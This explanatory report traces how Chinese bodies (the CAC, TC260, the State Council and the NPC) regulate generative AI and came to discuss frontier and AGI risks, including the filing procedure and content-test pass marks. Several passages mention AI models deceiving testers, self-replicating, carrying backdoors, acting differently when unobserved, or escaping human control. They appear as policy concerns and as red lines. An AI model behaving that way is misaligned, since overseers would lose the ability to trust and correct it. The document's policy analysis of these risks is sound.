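# How Chinese governance bodies came to address frontier AI and artificial general intelligence risks

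## The bodies that make Chinese AI policy and the terms they use

China governs artificial intelligence through binding rules, technical standards and political direction from the ruling Communist Party. In 2023, when regulators wrote the country's first rules for generative AI (chatbots and other systems that produce text, images or sound), they worried mostly about the content that reached the public. By 2026, official documents also included warnings about models that deceive their testers, improve themselves or escape human control. Most of those warnings are in documents that companies don't have to obey, so it matters who wrote each one and what force it has.

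### Who does what

The Party stands above the state. Its Central Committee meets in full once or twice a year to set strategy, and between those meetings the Politburo, some two dozen senior leaders under Xi Jinping, decides major questions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, found little evidence that Xi was closely involved in the early AI rules. State media had not credited him with directing them, and they were less uncompromising than policies he ran personally, such as the Covid lockdowns. According to Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Xi set the general direction with a 2018 speech calling for AI that is "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", and officials worked out the details. Xi has since become more visible on the subject, and gave the keynote at Shanghai's World AI Conference in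 July 2026, which DigiChina covered in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

The State Council, led by Premier Li Qiang, is China's cabinet. It sends bills to the legislature, makes regulations and issues "opinions" that steer officials and investment, such as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a programme to spread AI through the economy. Its statements usually put development first. Xinhua's report on the council's 29 June 2026 discussion of AI, *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), led with technical breakthroughs and very large computing clusters. *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026), from the consultancy Trivium China, concluded that Beijing was preparing to control which models reach the market, but it relied on thin evidence, namely a phrase about "holding the bottom line on AI safety" and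 a mention of testing and certification.

The National People's Congress (NPC) makes China's laws, and its Standing Committee handles most of the work between annual sessions. In one sitting on 6 November 2026, the committee adopted several laws, ratified the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization and removed the industry minister, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The committee answers to the Party, and its legislative plan for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), requires major legislative questions to go to the Party centre for instructions.

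Most of the binding text on AI comes from a lower-level body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. In Sheehan's reconstruction of the process, the CAC brought its concerns to the Central Committee, drafted the rules once it had approval, borrowed experts from other ministries' think tanks, and then recruited those ministries as co-signatories so that they would help enforce the rules. Its original job is controlling online content. Sheehan doubted in 2023 that it could remain the lead regulator once regulation moved on to frontier research, but it was still issuing the main rules in 2026.

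The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the AI industry. Both it and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, have co-signed several of the CAC's rules. The science ministry played a large part in the 2017 national AI plan and early ethics principles, but a smaller one afterwards. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has a less clear role. It issued none of the AI governance documents that Sheehan lists for 2017 to 2023, and outsiders see mainly its public warnings.

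Less familiar bodies do the technical work. TC260, a committee of the national standards system that works under the CAC's guidance, writes most of the standards on AI safety. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, handles cyber incidents and is also under the CAC. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's think tank, has tested AI products since 2018. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions, points out that companies have a reason to take part in the tests because good scores help them sell their products.

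A fairly small circle of experts advises these bodies, so the same people can warn about a risk in public, advise on it in private and later draft the standard. Xue Lan heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led one of the unofficial drafts of an AI law. Zhou Bowen directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. Since March 2026 he has also chaired WG9, TC260's new working group on AI safety, whose vice-chairs include officials from CNCERT and CAICT, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In February 2025, leading institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's "self-described counterpart" to foreign AI safety institutes.

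### What binds a company

Chinese policy documents can look alike in translation, and headlines about "China's new AI rules" have covered everything from statutes to professors' proposals. The table lists the instruments from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it obliges a company to do | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Comply, or face fines, closure or prosecution | No general AI law yet |
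| Administrative regulation | State Council | Comply, or face penalties | No general AI regulation yet |
| Departmental rule | CAC and ministries, often jointly | Comply: file services, assess risks, control content | Generative AI measures (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard | National standards authorities | Meet the technical requirement | Labels on AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended national standard | National standards authorities | Nothing by itself, though regulators may rely on it | Security requirements for generative AI (2025) |
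| Technical document | TC260 | Nothing by itself, though regulators may rely on it | Earlier version of those requirements (2024) |
| Framework | TC260 and partners | Nothing | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Expert draft | Legal scholars | Nothing | Proposed AI laws |

The State Council announced in June 2023 that it would begin preparing an AI law, and Sheehan thought a draft might appear that year or the next. More than three years later, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no unified national law on AI, though an official of the state planning agency had just promised to speed up work on one. The State Council and the NPC Standing Committee, which would have to produce the law, seem to differ on its urgency. The State Council's agenda for 2026 calls for faster comprehensive legislation, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity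 legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The Standing Committee's plan does not include AI among the 15 bills already under review or the 19 due for a first reading. It lists AI among subjects for research and drafting, which legislators will take up if circumstances allow. Lawmakers added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but it created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

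Most binding requirements therefore come from departmental rules. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry's rules need a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, so the CAC ties its AI rules to existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the rules on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. They took effect on 15 July. A platform whose chatbots have more than 100,000 monthly users must now submit a security assessment, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

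Recommended standards are voluntary in principle, but they can be mandatory in practice for companies that want to sell in China. A company must file a public chatbot with the CAC before launching it, and Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, describes passing the regulator's standards as part of that filing.

This arrangement has so far produced little on frontier risks. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on testing generative AI that encouraged developers to watch for long-term risks, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but set no tests for them. That May, the committee dropped the passage when it turned the document into a draft national standard, a more authoritative form. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that the final 2025 standards also covered only present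 harms.

### From advice to rule

Sheehan describes Chinese AI policymaking as a funnel with four layers. The first is a change in the world, such as the arrival of ChatGPT. In the second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine whether the change counts as a problem, and of what kind. In the third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over remedies, within limits that tighten as a subject becomes politically sensitive. In the fourth, the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into policy documents. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers, and most of the activity on AI has been in the last two.

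Debate outside the government has influenced the law. Party officials first became uneasy about recommendation algorithms in 2017, because apps made by the technology company ByteDance were choosing the news that people saw. By the time the CAC finished its rules on those algorithms in December 2021, academics and reporters had documented the dangerous schedules that software imposed on food-delivery couriers, and the rules included protections for workers. Tencent, another technology company, got the word "deepfakes" replaced with its own milder term, "deep synthesis", which became the name of the 2022 regulation. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes these influences in more detail. A Central Committee document of December 2020 also mattered as a political signal, because it was the first Party policy text to call specifically for measures on both technologies.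 Final rules followed after one year for algorithms and two years for deepfakes.

Technical advice on severe risks also passes through the standards system. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, treat the AI Safety Governance Framework as a view into the Party's "deliberative process", meaning how the party-state studies a new technology before it commits itself. Under the CAC's guidance, TC260 and CNCERT brought together specialists from state institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei to list risks and pair them with technical countermeasures. TC260 then worked out which standards the list would require and published a draft plan in January 2025, four months after the first version of the framework. Ten days after the second version appeared that September, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard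 for grading AI risks. Regulators can cite such standards in rules or use them to judge filings.

Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding requirements much faster than the United States does. China has moved quickly, but the finished standards they cite concern labels on AI-generated content, a long-standing interest of the CAC, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a standard on loss of control would become binding. Sheehan's funnel has a similar limit, since he built it from three sets of rules that all dealt largely with online information.

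In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, argued that regulators could also take a shorter route, adding new questions to existing procedures without a new law. Developers already had to assess their own services when they registered them, but those checks were about social stability and data security. If officials came to fear AI-assisted biological weapons, Ng said, they could plausibly ask developers to assess that risk in the same paperwork.

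### Four terms that translate badly

*Anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. In 2018, Xi instructed that AI be made *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Translated as "safe", this reads as advice to engineers to build systems that do no harm and that operators can stop. Translated as "secure", it reads as an instruction to protect the technology from enemies and keep it in Chinese hands. The choice also changes the meaning of "controllable", from an operator's control over a machine to a government's control over a technology. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites Sheehan's view that the Party historically used this language to mean mainly national security and sovereign control.

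Researchers disagree about whether the meaning of *anquan* has changed since then. Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that it had begun to include the dangers that worry foreign researchers. Colville urges caution about this claim. The 2025 generative AI standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first among *anquan* risks, and ten of the 17 companies that had signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to that standard. The same firms therefore used the same word for catastrophic accidents and for political censorship. Colville's evidence shows that the political meaning came first in the binding system, though it does not rule out that the other meaning has also been becoming more important.

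*Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the severe risks that come with their capabilities. The category changes as models improve, so a frontier model of 2023 is ordinary by 2026.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI able to do most intellectual tasks a human can. The Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, translates most literally as "general-purpose AI", and officials sometimes use it for the large models already on sale. When a city's policy document promises support for 通用人工智能, the city may have superhuman machines in mind or may only want more chatbot companies, and the rest of the document normally makes clear which.

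*Loss of control* (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but the phrase has other uses. In the second version of the governance framework, TC260 warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That passage is about dangerous information reaching terrorists, which could happen even if the AI follows human instructions. The committee addressed machines that escape human control elsewhere in the framework, so a simple count of the phrase would combine the two meanings.

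### Concordia AI as a source

Much English-language reporting on these subjects comes from Concordia AI, which describes itself as a social enterprise. It also takes part in some of the work it covers. In March 2024, it issued a joint call with CAICT for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks. Issue #19 of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, came out late because staff had been taking part in the Paris AI summit that the issue covered. Concordia AI held its own forum at the World AI Conference in 2025, according to its *World AI Conference Recap*, and another at the 2026 conference, where it also launched a new version of its AI risk monitoring platform. The newsletter's archive carries news of these projects alongside news of Chinese policy.

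The most likely distortion comes from selection. A newsletter about AI safety will naturally pick out the paragraph on loss of control from a long document about industrial growth, and a reader who sees only that paragraph may overrate its importance. Concordia AI does publish findings that conflict with its own concerns. For instance, its *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

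## The 2023 generative AI rules and the content tests behind them

The CAC published its first draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, a little over four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other agencies on 10 July, as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August. The CAC still cites the measures as the basis for its filing procedure, the closest thing China has to a control on which AI models reach the public.

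### What the Interim Measures require

The Measures cover anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. That includes companies that sell access through an API, which lets other firms' software use the model. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it in-house without being subject to the Measures.

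Most of the duties concern what the service produces. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Party's official list of national virtues, and keep out illegal material, such as incitement to subversion or separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity and false information. They must also take steps against discrimination and respect other people's intellectual property, privacy, reputation and health. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

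Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, trace this term to the CAC's 2019 internet rules and find that it fits badly, because a chatbot's output also depends on what the user typed. The choice of term shows that the CAC extended its existing system for websites and platforms to the new technology.

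Training data must also come from lawful sources and must not infringe intellectual property, and using personal information generally requires the person's consent. If people label the data by hand, the provider must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

The April draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), would have required much more.

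| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No stated exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that it is true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve quality |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model, with no deadline |
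| Security assessment and filing | Every public service | Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |

*China's censors back down on generative AI*, from the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, describes the final rules as among the most heavily amended regulations in the CAC's history. No developer could have guaranteed that the billions of pieces of text used to train a large model were true. Sun and Zeng think that objections from companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, and from research institutes under the industry ministry, probably led to several of the changes. The final rules kept the political prohibitions almost unchanged.

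Outside analysts saw the same priorities in the wider debate. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University concluded from four Chinese texts that managing threats to the regime came first, ahead of AI's economic promise (Arcesati and Creemers, *Chinese Assessments of AI*). Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* drew a similar conclusion from the rules themselves, which impose lighter advance duties for risks other than loss of control over information.

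### How a company files a model

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". It refers to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms for the procedure, and those rules let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. Read literally, Article 17 therefore allows a company to launch a service before filing.

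The CAC made the filing requirement stricter. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through filing in 2024. The lawyers described two parallel systems. The older algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the new one for generative AI required officials to test the model before launch. One lawyer explained that "practice started first", and that formal law might follow later. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still describe a "dual filing" requirement.

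A guide from the city government of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the newer procedure in six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial internet regulator and obtains a filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, which include a security assessment report, the user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It assesses the model internally and creates test accounts for the officials.
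4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial regulator.
5. The provincial regulator reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits again. Otherwise the case goes to the CAC in Beijing.
6. The CAC carries out its own review and technical evaluation, then either issues a filing number or requires the company to file again.

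Only some of the test accounts include the company's extra moderation filters, so officials can compare the filtered service with the model without them. An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local registration, which doesn't require a security assessment report.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that many firms only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan considered it a licence because regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews mostly support Sheehan, since the process was effectively a licence for companies waiting to launch. Companies could go through several rounds of retraining, and one lawyer said that it wasn't really possible to fail, because a company whose model did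 not pass would adjust it and try again.

Many companies have completed the filing process. The CAC had accepted 190 services by August 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* shows 302 by the end of that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 by the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, with another 955 apps and functions in the lighter registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Foreign brands also file. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its Apple Intelligence service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

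### The 31 risks and the pass marks

The Measures do not specify how safe a model has to be. Numerical thresholds first appeared in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), released on 29 February as technical document TC260-003. It set out how companies should carry out the assessment they submit when filing. Some of the companies subject to that assessment, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and Zhipu AI, helped to draft the document alongside state institutes and universities.

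The document lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, including subversion and "false and harmful information". Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

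A company then builds its test materials around the list. It needs at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers, including at least 50 for each political or discriminatory risk and 20 for each of the others. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. A third holds at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The third bank prevents a model from passing by refusing anything that mentions Chinese politics. The company also needs a library of about 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week.

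The table follows an imaginary chatbot through the assessment. The samples and pass marks are TC260's minimums, and the results are invented.

| Check | Sample | Pass mark | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 130 bad items, 96.75% clean: pass |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% clean | 98.8% clean: pass |
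| Answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 70 bad answers, 93%: pass |
| Answers, checked with keywords | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 40 bad answers, 96%: pass |
| Answers, checked by a classifier model | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 85 bad answers, 91.5%: pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused, 96%: pass |
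| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused, 8%: fail |

This chatbot wrongly refuses too many questions. Its developer has to cut those refusals from 24 to 15 or fewer while still refusing at least 285 of the questions in the row above. One failed item does not automatically block a launch. Under TC260's scheme, the report's conclusion would be that the model met the requirements "partially", and the company would explain how it planned to address the failure. The regulator then decides whether that is good enough.

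The pass marks are averages, so a model can do very badly on one subject and still pass. Suppose a political risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000. A random draw of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and a model that answered all 25 badly would lose only 2.5 of the 10 percentage points it is allowed. The refusal test might not catch the problem either. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 covered that risk, a draw of 300 would include about 12, and a model could miss all of them and stay within its limit of 15. Averaging may be tolerable for offensive or inaccurate answers, but it would make little sense for instructions on building a biological weapon, where a single usable answer could lead to great harm.

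### One sentence about long-term risks

TC260-003 gives its advice on long-term risks in one sentence of its general provisions. The sentence covers AI that can deceive, replicate itself or modify itself, and AI that could help write malicious software or create biological or chemical weapons.

No test accompanies this sentence, because it is in Chapter 4 and the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. Companies therefore do not have to record whether they complied with it. The three question banks need only cover the 31 listed risks, which do not include deception or self-replication. Weapons instructions might count as a threat to national security or as "other content prohibited by laws", but TC260 did not require any questions about them. A developer could ignore the sentence and still report that its model fully met the requirements.

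The national standard that replaced the document omits the sentence. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks and the minimum sizes for the question banks. The 90 percent pass rate for answers is now in the main text, while most of the testing detail is in an appendix marked "for reference". Its additions include checks for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), requirements for models that run on phones, and test questions in every language and medium that the service supports.

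The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's name can mean either "security" or "safety". The drafters used "security" in their English title, but CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2024 draft (*Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*), preferred "safety" because the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems. In a note to the final standard, CSET questioned how far regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing intensely and releasing models quickly.

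TC260 could discuss severe risks more freely in its non-binding Safety Governance Framework. The framework covered loss of control, but companies filed their models under a standard that did not require them to address it.

### Labels and AI companions

Content regulation kept growing while the language about frontier risks developed elsewhere. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) surveys rules from those on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to those on AI companions in 2026. Regulators wrote each for a particular kind of application, and none of the rules in the survey singles out models by capability.

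Labelling began with the deep synthesis rules, which took effect in January 2023, and the Interim Measures extended it to images and video from generative AI. Since September 2025, a dedicated set of measures and a mandatory national standard have required both a label that people can see or hear and one hidden in the file's metadata so that platforms can detect it. In February 2026 the internet regulators began a crackdown on false information spread without AI labels, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The purpose is still to control information, although labels also protect people from fraud and impersonation.

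The April 2026 rules on humanlike companions address a different harm, the harm a chatbot can do to someone who becomes attached to it. Concordia AI compared the final text with the December 2025 draft and found that regulators had again softened their first proposal. The draft covered humanlike AI in general, but the final rules apply only to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction" and exempt tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft would also have required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The final rules instead require companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

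Protection for children became stricter. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or virtual family member, must get a parent's consent for users under 14, and must provide different modes for different age groups. These services also go through the filing system. One of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 offered humanlike interaction, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China.

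The companion rules show that the CAC can extend its system to a new kind of harm within a few months of publishing a draft. But emotional dependence still comes from users' conversations with a service offered to the public, which is the kind of case the system was built for.

### Could the filing gate hold back a dangerous model?

Officials already test models before launch, so several observers have suggested that they could use the same procedure against severe risks. Ng proposed adding biological weapons to the self-assessment. Bit Wise wrote that a licensing system could become "a more formidable instrument for governing future frontier AI risks". In August 2026, Compliance Week made the argument in a headline, *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is known for its hacking ability.

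The legal basis is fairly broad. The Measures list national security among their purposes, and Article 16 requires ministries to write more detailed rules for different types and grades of service. Under Article 19, a provider facing an inspection must explain its training data and algorithms and give officials technical help. Regulators can order a company to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious, and under Article 20 the CAC can have non-compliant foreign services blocked. In practice, the CAC can also keep asking for changes instead of issuing a filing number.

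But a suspension has to follow a violation, and no duty in the Measures mentions a model's dangerous abilities. If officials found that a chatbot gave acceptable answers but could also break into computer networks, they would probably have to rely on a general national security clause or their informal power to delay. A new departmental rule or a revised filing standard would give them a firmer basis for acting. Neither would need a legislative vote, so Ng is right that China could do this without an AI law.

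The known uses of these powers are much narrower. There is no official account of what the CAC tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content was the main priority. The rules also put indirect pressure on companies through app stores. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered access to ChatGPT, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits, as Han Kun reported in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). There is no publicly known case of the CAC holding back a model because it could deceive people or help make weapons, but such a case could have gone unnoticed because the CAC publishes only successful filings.

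The bigger difficulty is when the check takes place. A test before public launch comes at about the right time to address the risk that the public will use a chatbot for hacking or for help with a weapon. It comes too late for a model that escapes control during training, or that its developer uses internally to build the next one, because the Measures exempt both training and internal use. They also regulate services and contain no specific provision on publishing a model's weights, the trained parameters that let other people run it.

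Limited capacity might be less of an obstacle to a special review of frontier models than it appears. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full reviews for high-risk models only. That August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce costs for companies. The CAC has since accepted more than a thousand further services, but only a few developers build models near the frontier, so reviewing them separately would add little to the total. Officials would need different tests, though, because a bank of 2,000 questions designed to detect forbidden content cannot show whether an AI system would behave differently when it was no longer being tested.

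## How artificial general intelligence entered official and expert discussion, 2023 to 2024

China's leaders took up artificial general intelligence as a matter of economic growth while the CAC was still taking comments on its draft rules for generative AI. The published summary of the Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy, held on 28 April 2023, mentioned the subject in one sentence. No earlier Politburo statement had mentioned it, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. In the English version, Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), the leaders said that "importance must be attached to the development of artificial general intelligence", and that China should foster innovation while "remaining on high alert against risks".

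That sentence comes in a paragraph on modernising industry, straight after plans for electric-car chargers and the power grid, and the leaders did not say which risks they had in mind. The English also makes the warning sound firmer than it was. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translates the Chinese phrase, 重视防范风险, as "importance should be attached to risk prevention", while the South China Morning Post chose "take risk prevention into account". You Chuanman, who studies regulation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, told the newspaper that the tricky part for the authorities was consumers' access to uncensored information: "In essence, it's about the content." Given what the CAC had proposed earlier that month, this is the most likely meaning of "risks", though the sentence could cover others.

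### A goal before it was a danger

The State Council had shown some interest in more flexible AI six years earlier. Its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the long research agenda includes brain-inspired computing, quantum computing and machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities", meaning systems that can cope with problems unlike those in their training data. The plan's opening assessment mentions risks to jobs, privacy, social stability and international relations, and promises "safe, reliable, and controllable" development, but does not mention machines escaping their operators' control.

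Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues that the State Council's 2017 plan began a continuous policy. In this account, AGI moved steadily from an implicit aim in 2017 to an explicit national goal by 2025. The best evidence in the plan is a phrase that Johnson translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese phrase contains 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI. But DigiChina's translators rendered what seems to be the same phrase as "common AI data models and theories", which suggests only widely usable models. Johnson also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" the term by name. The plan therefore supports the weaker claim that the State Council wanted AI that could do more than one task.

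Johnson's claims about institutions are better supported. In 2020 the Beijing city government and the science ministry backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, led by Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a human, which is what AGI ordinarily means.

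The Beijing Municipal Government (2023) acted again within weeks of the 2023 Politburo meeting, announcing 21 measures to promote what its English summary calls the AGI sector. They cover computing power (three measures), data (three), models and their supporting technology (five), applications (six) and supervision (four). Heide found that computing power was the main worry, probably because American export controls had made advanced chips scarce. The applications include customer support in finance, help with medical diagnosis and answers to residents' questions about public services, all of which companies could attempt with the models of 2023. Only one measure, on general agents, robots and brain-inspired systems, clearly points to something more ambitious.

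The supervision measures mostly offer companies help, for instance with the CAC's security assessment and filing. Heide, who worked from the Chinese documents, also noticed support for research on "intent alignment" (人类意图对齐), which tries to make a model do what people want. The city's English summary leaves that out. The Party newspaper Global Times reported that Beijing's wider plan for 2023 to 2025 projected "artificial general intelligence taking shape" by 2025. This makes more sense as a target for large models, which the plan covers in detail, than as a forecast of human-level machines.

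By May 2024, Shanghai, Guangdong and Anhui had followed with their own policies on AGI or large models, according to Concordia AI's survey *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse 2024). Anhui's government co-hosted a national contest for AGI applications that drew more than 300 teams, and some winners could get subsidies if they set up in the province. The central government was less keen on the term. Its annual work report in March 2024 launched the "AI+" programme but mentioned neither AGI nor large models, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson's account of steady progress towards an explicit national goal.

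### Warnings about losing control

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called for preventing the loss of control over advanced AI in a speech on 26 May 2023, a month after the Politburo meeting. Most of the speech was about the benefits of large models. Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #1* that it knew of no earlier public reference to the subject by the head of a major Chinese technology company. Li proposed international rules and made clear that China should take part in writing them.

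Four days later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not mention control or explain how AI would kill people. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed it. Zeng had also signed an open letter in March calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American research group that campaigns for an international halt to work on superintelligence, and its memo collects the most encouraging Chinese statements MIRI could find.

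Zeng made a fuller argument on 18 July 2023, when the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. He spoke as an expert, although he also sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee. He told the Council that AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction" in both the short and long term. His long-term argument was that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. He doubted that generative AI was really intelligent, because he thought it lacked understanding, and he did not base this argument on the chatbots of the day. He asked for a Security Council working group on AI and for humans to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons.

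China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, addressed the same meeting. His speech is better evidence of official policy, since an ambassador speaks for the government, but it is vaguer. Zhang compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway wild horse" and said that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", but he did not explain what might make a system hard to stop. He also warned about terrorists misusing AI and accused an unnamed developed country of seeking "technological hegemony".

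That October, the foreign ministry published a fuller position, the Global AI Governance Initiative. It asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and to make their systems easier to explain and predict. Again, it does not describe how control might fail. Much of the text covers other aims, including an international AI institution within the UN framework.

Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit, along with the United States and other countries. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do. The declaration went further than China's own initiative because it treated loss of control as possible without bad intent. But British officials hosted the negotiation,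 and China's signature shows only that Beijing could accept the wording. In the opening session, Wu Zhaohui, then a vice-minister of science and technology, made more familiar points, calling for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have more of a say. None of these diplomatic texts created duties for Chinese companies.

The most specific statements came from a series of private meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their conveners included the foreign computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and, from Tsinghua University, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and the former Baidu president Zhang Yaqin. After each of the first two meetings, in October 2023 and March 2024, the participants declared that loss of control could lead to human extinction. At the second, in Beijing, they agreed on five red lines, under which AI systems should not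 copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, help develop weapons, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people. The signatories included Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the chief executive of Zhipu AI and, in a personal capacity, ByteDance's head of research.

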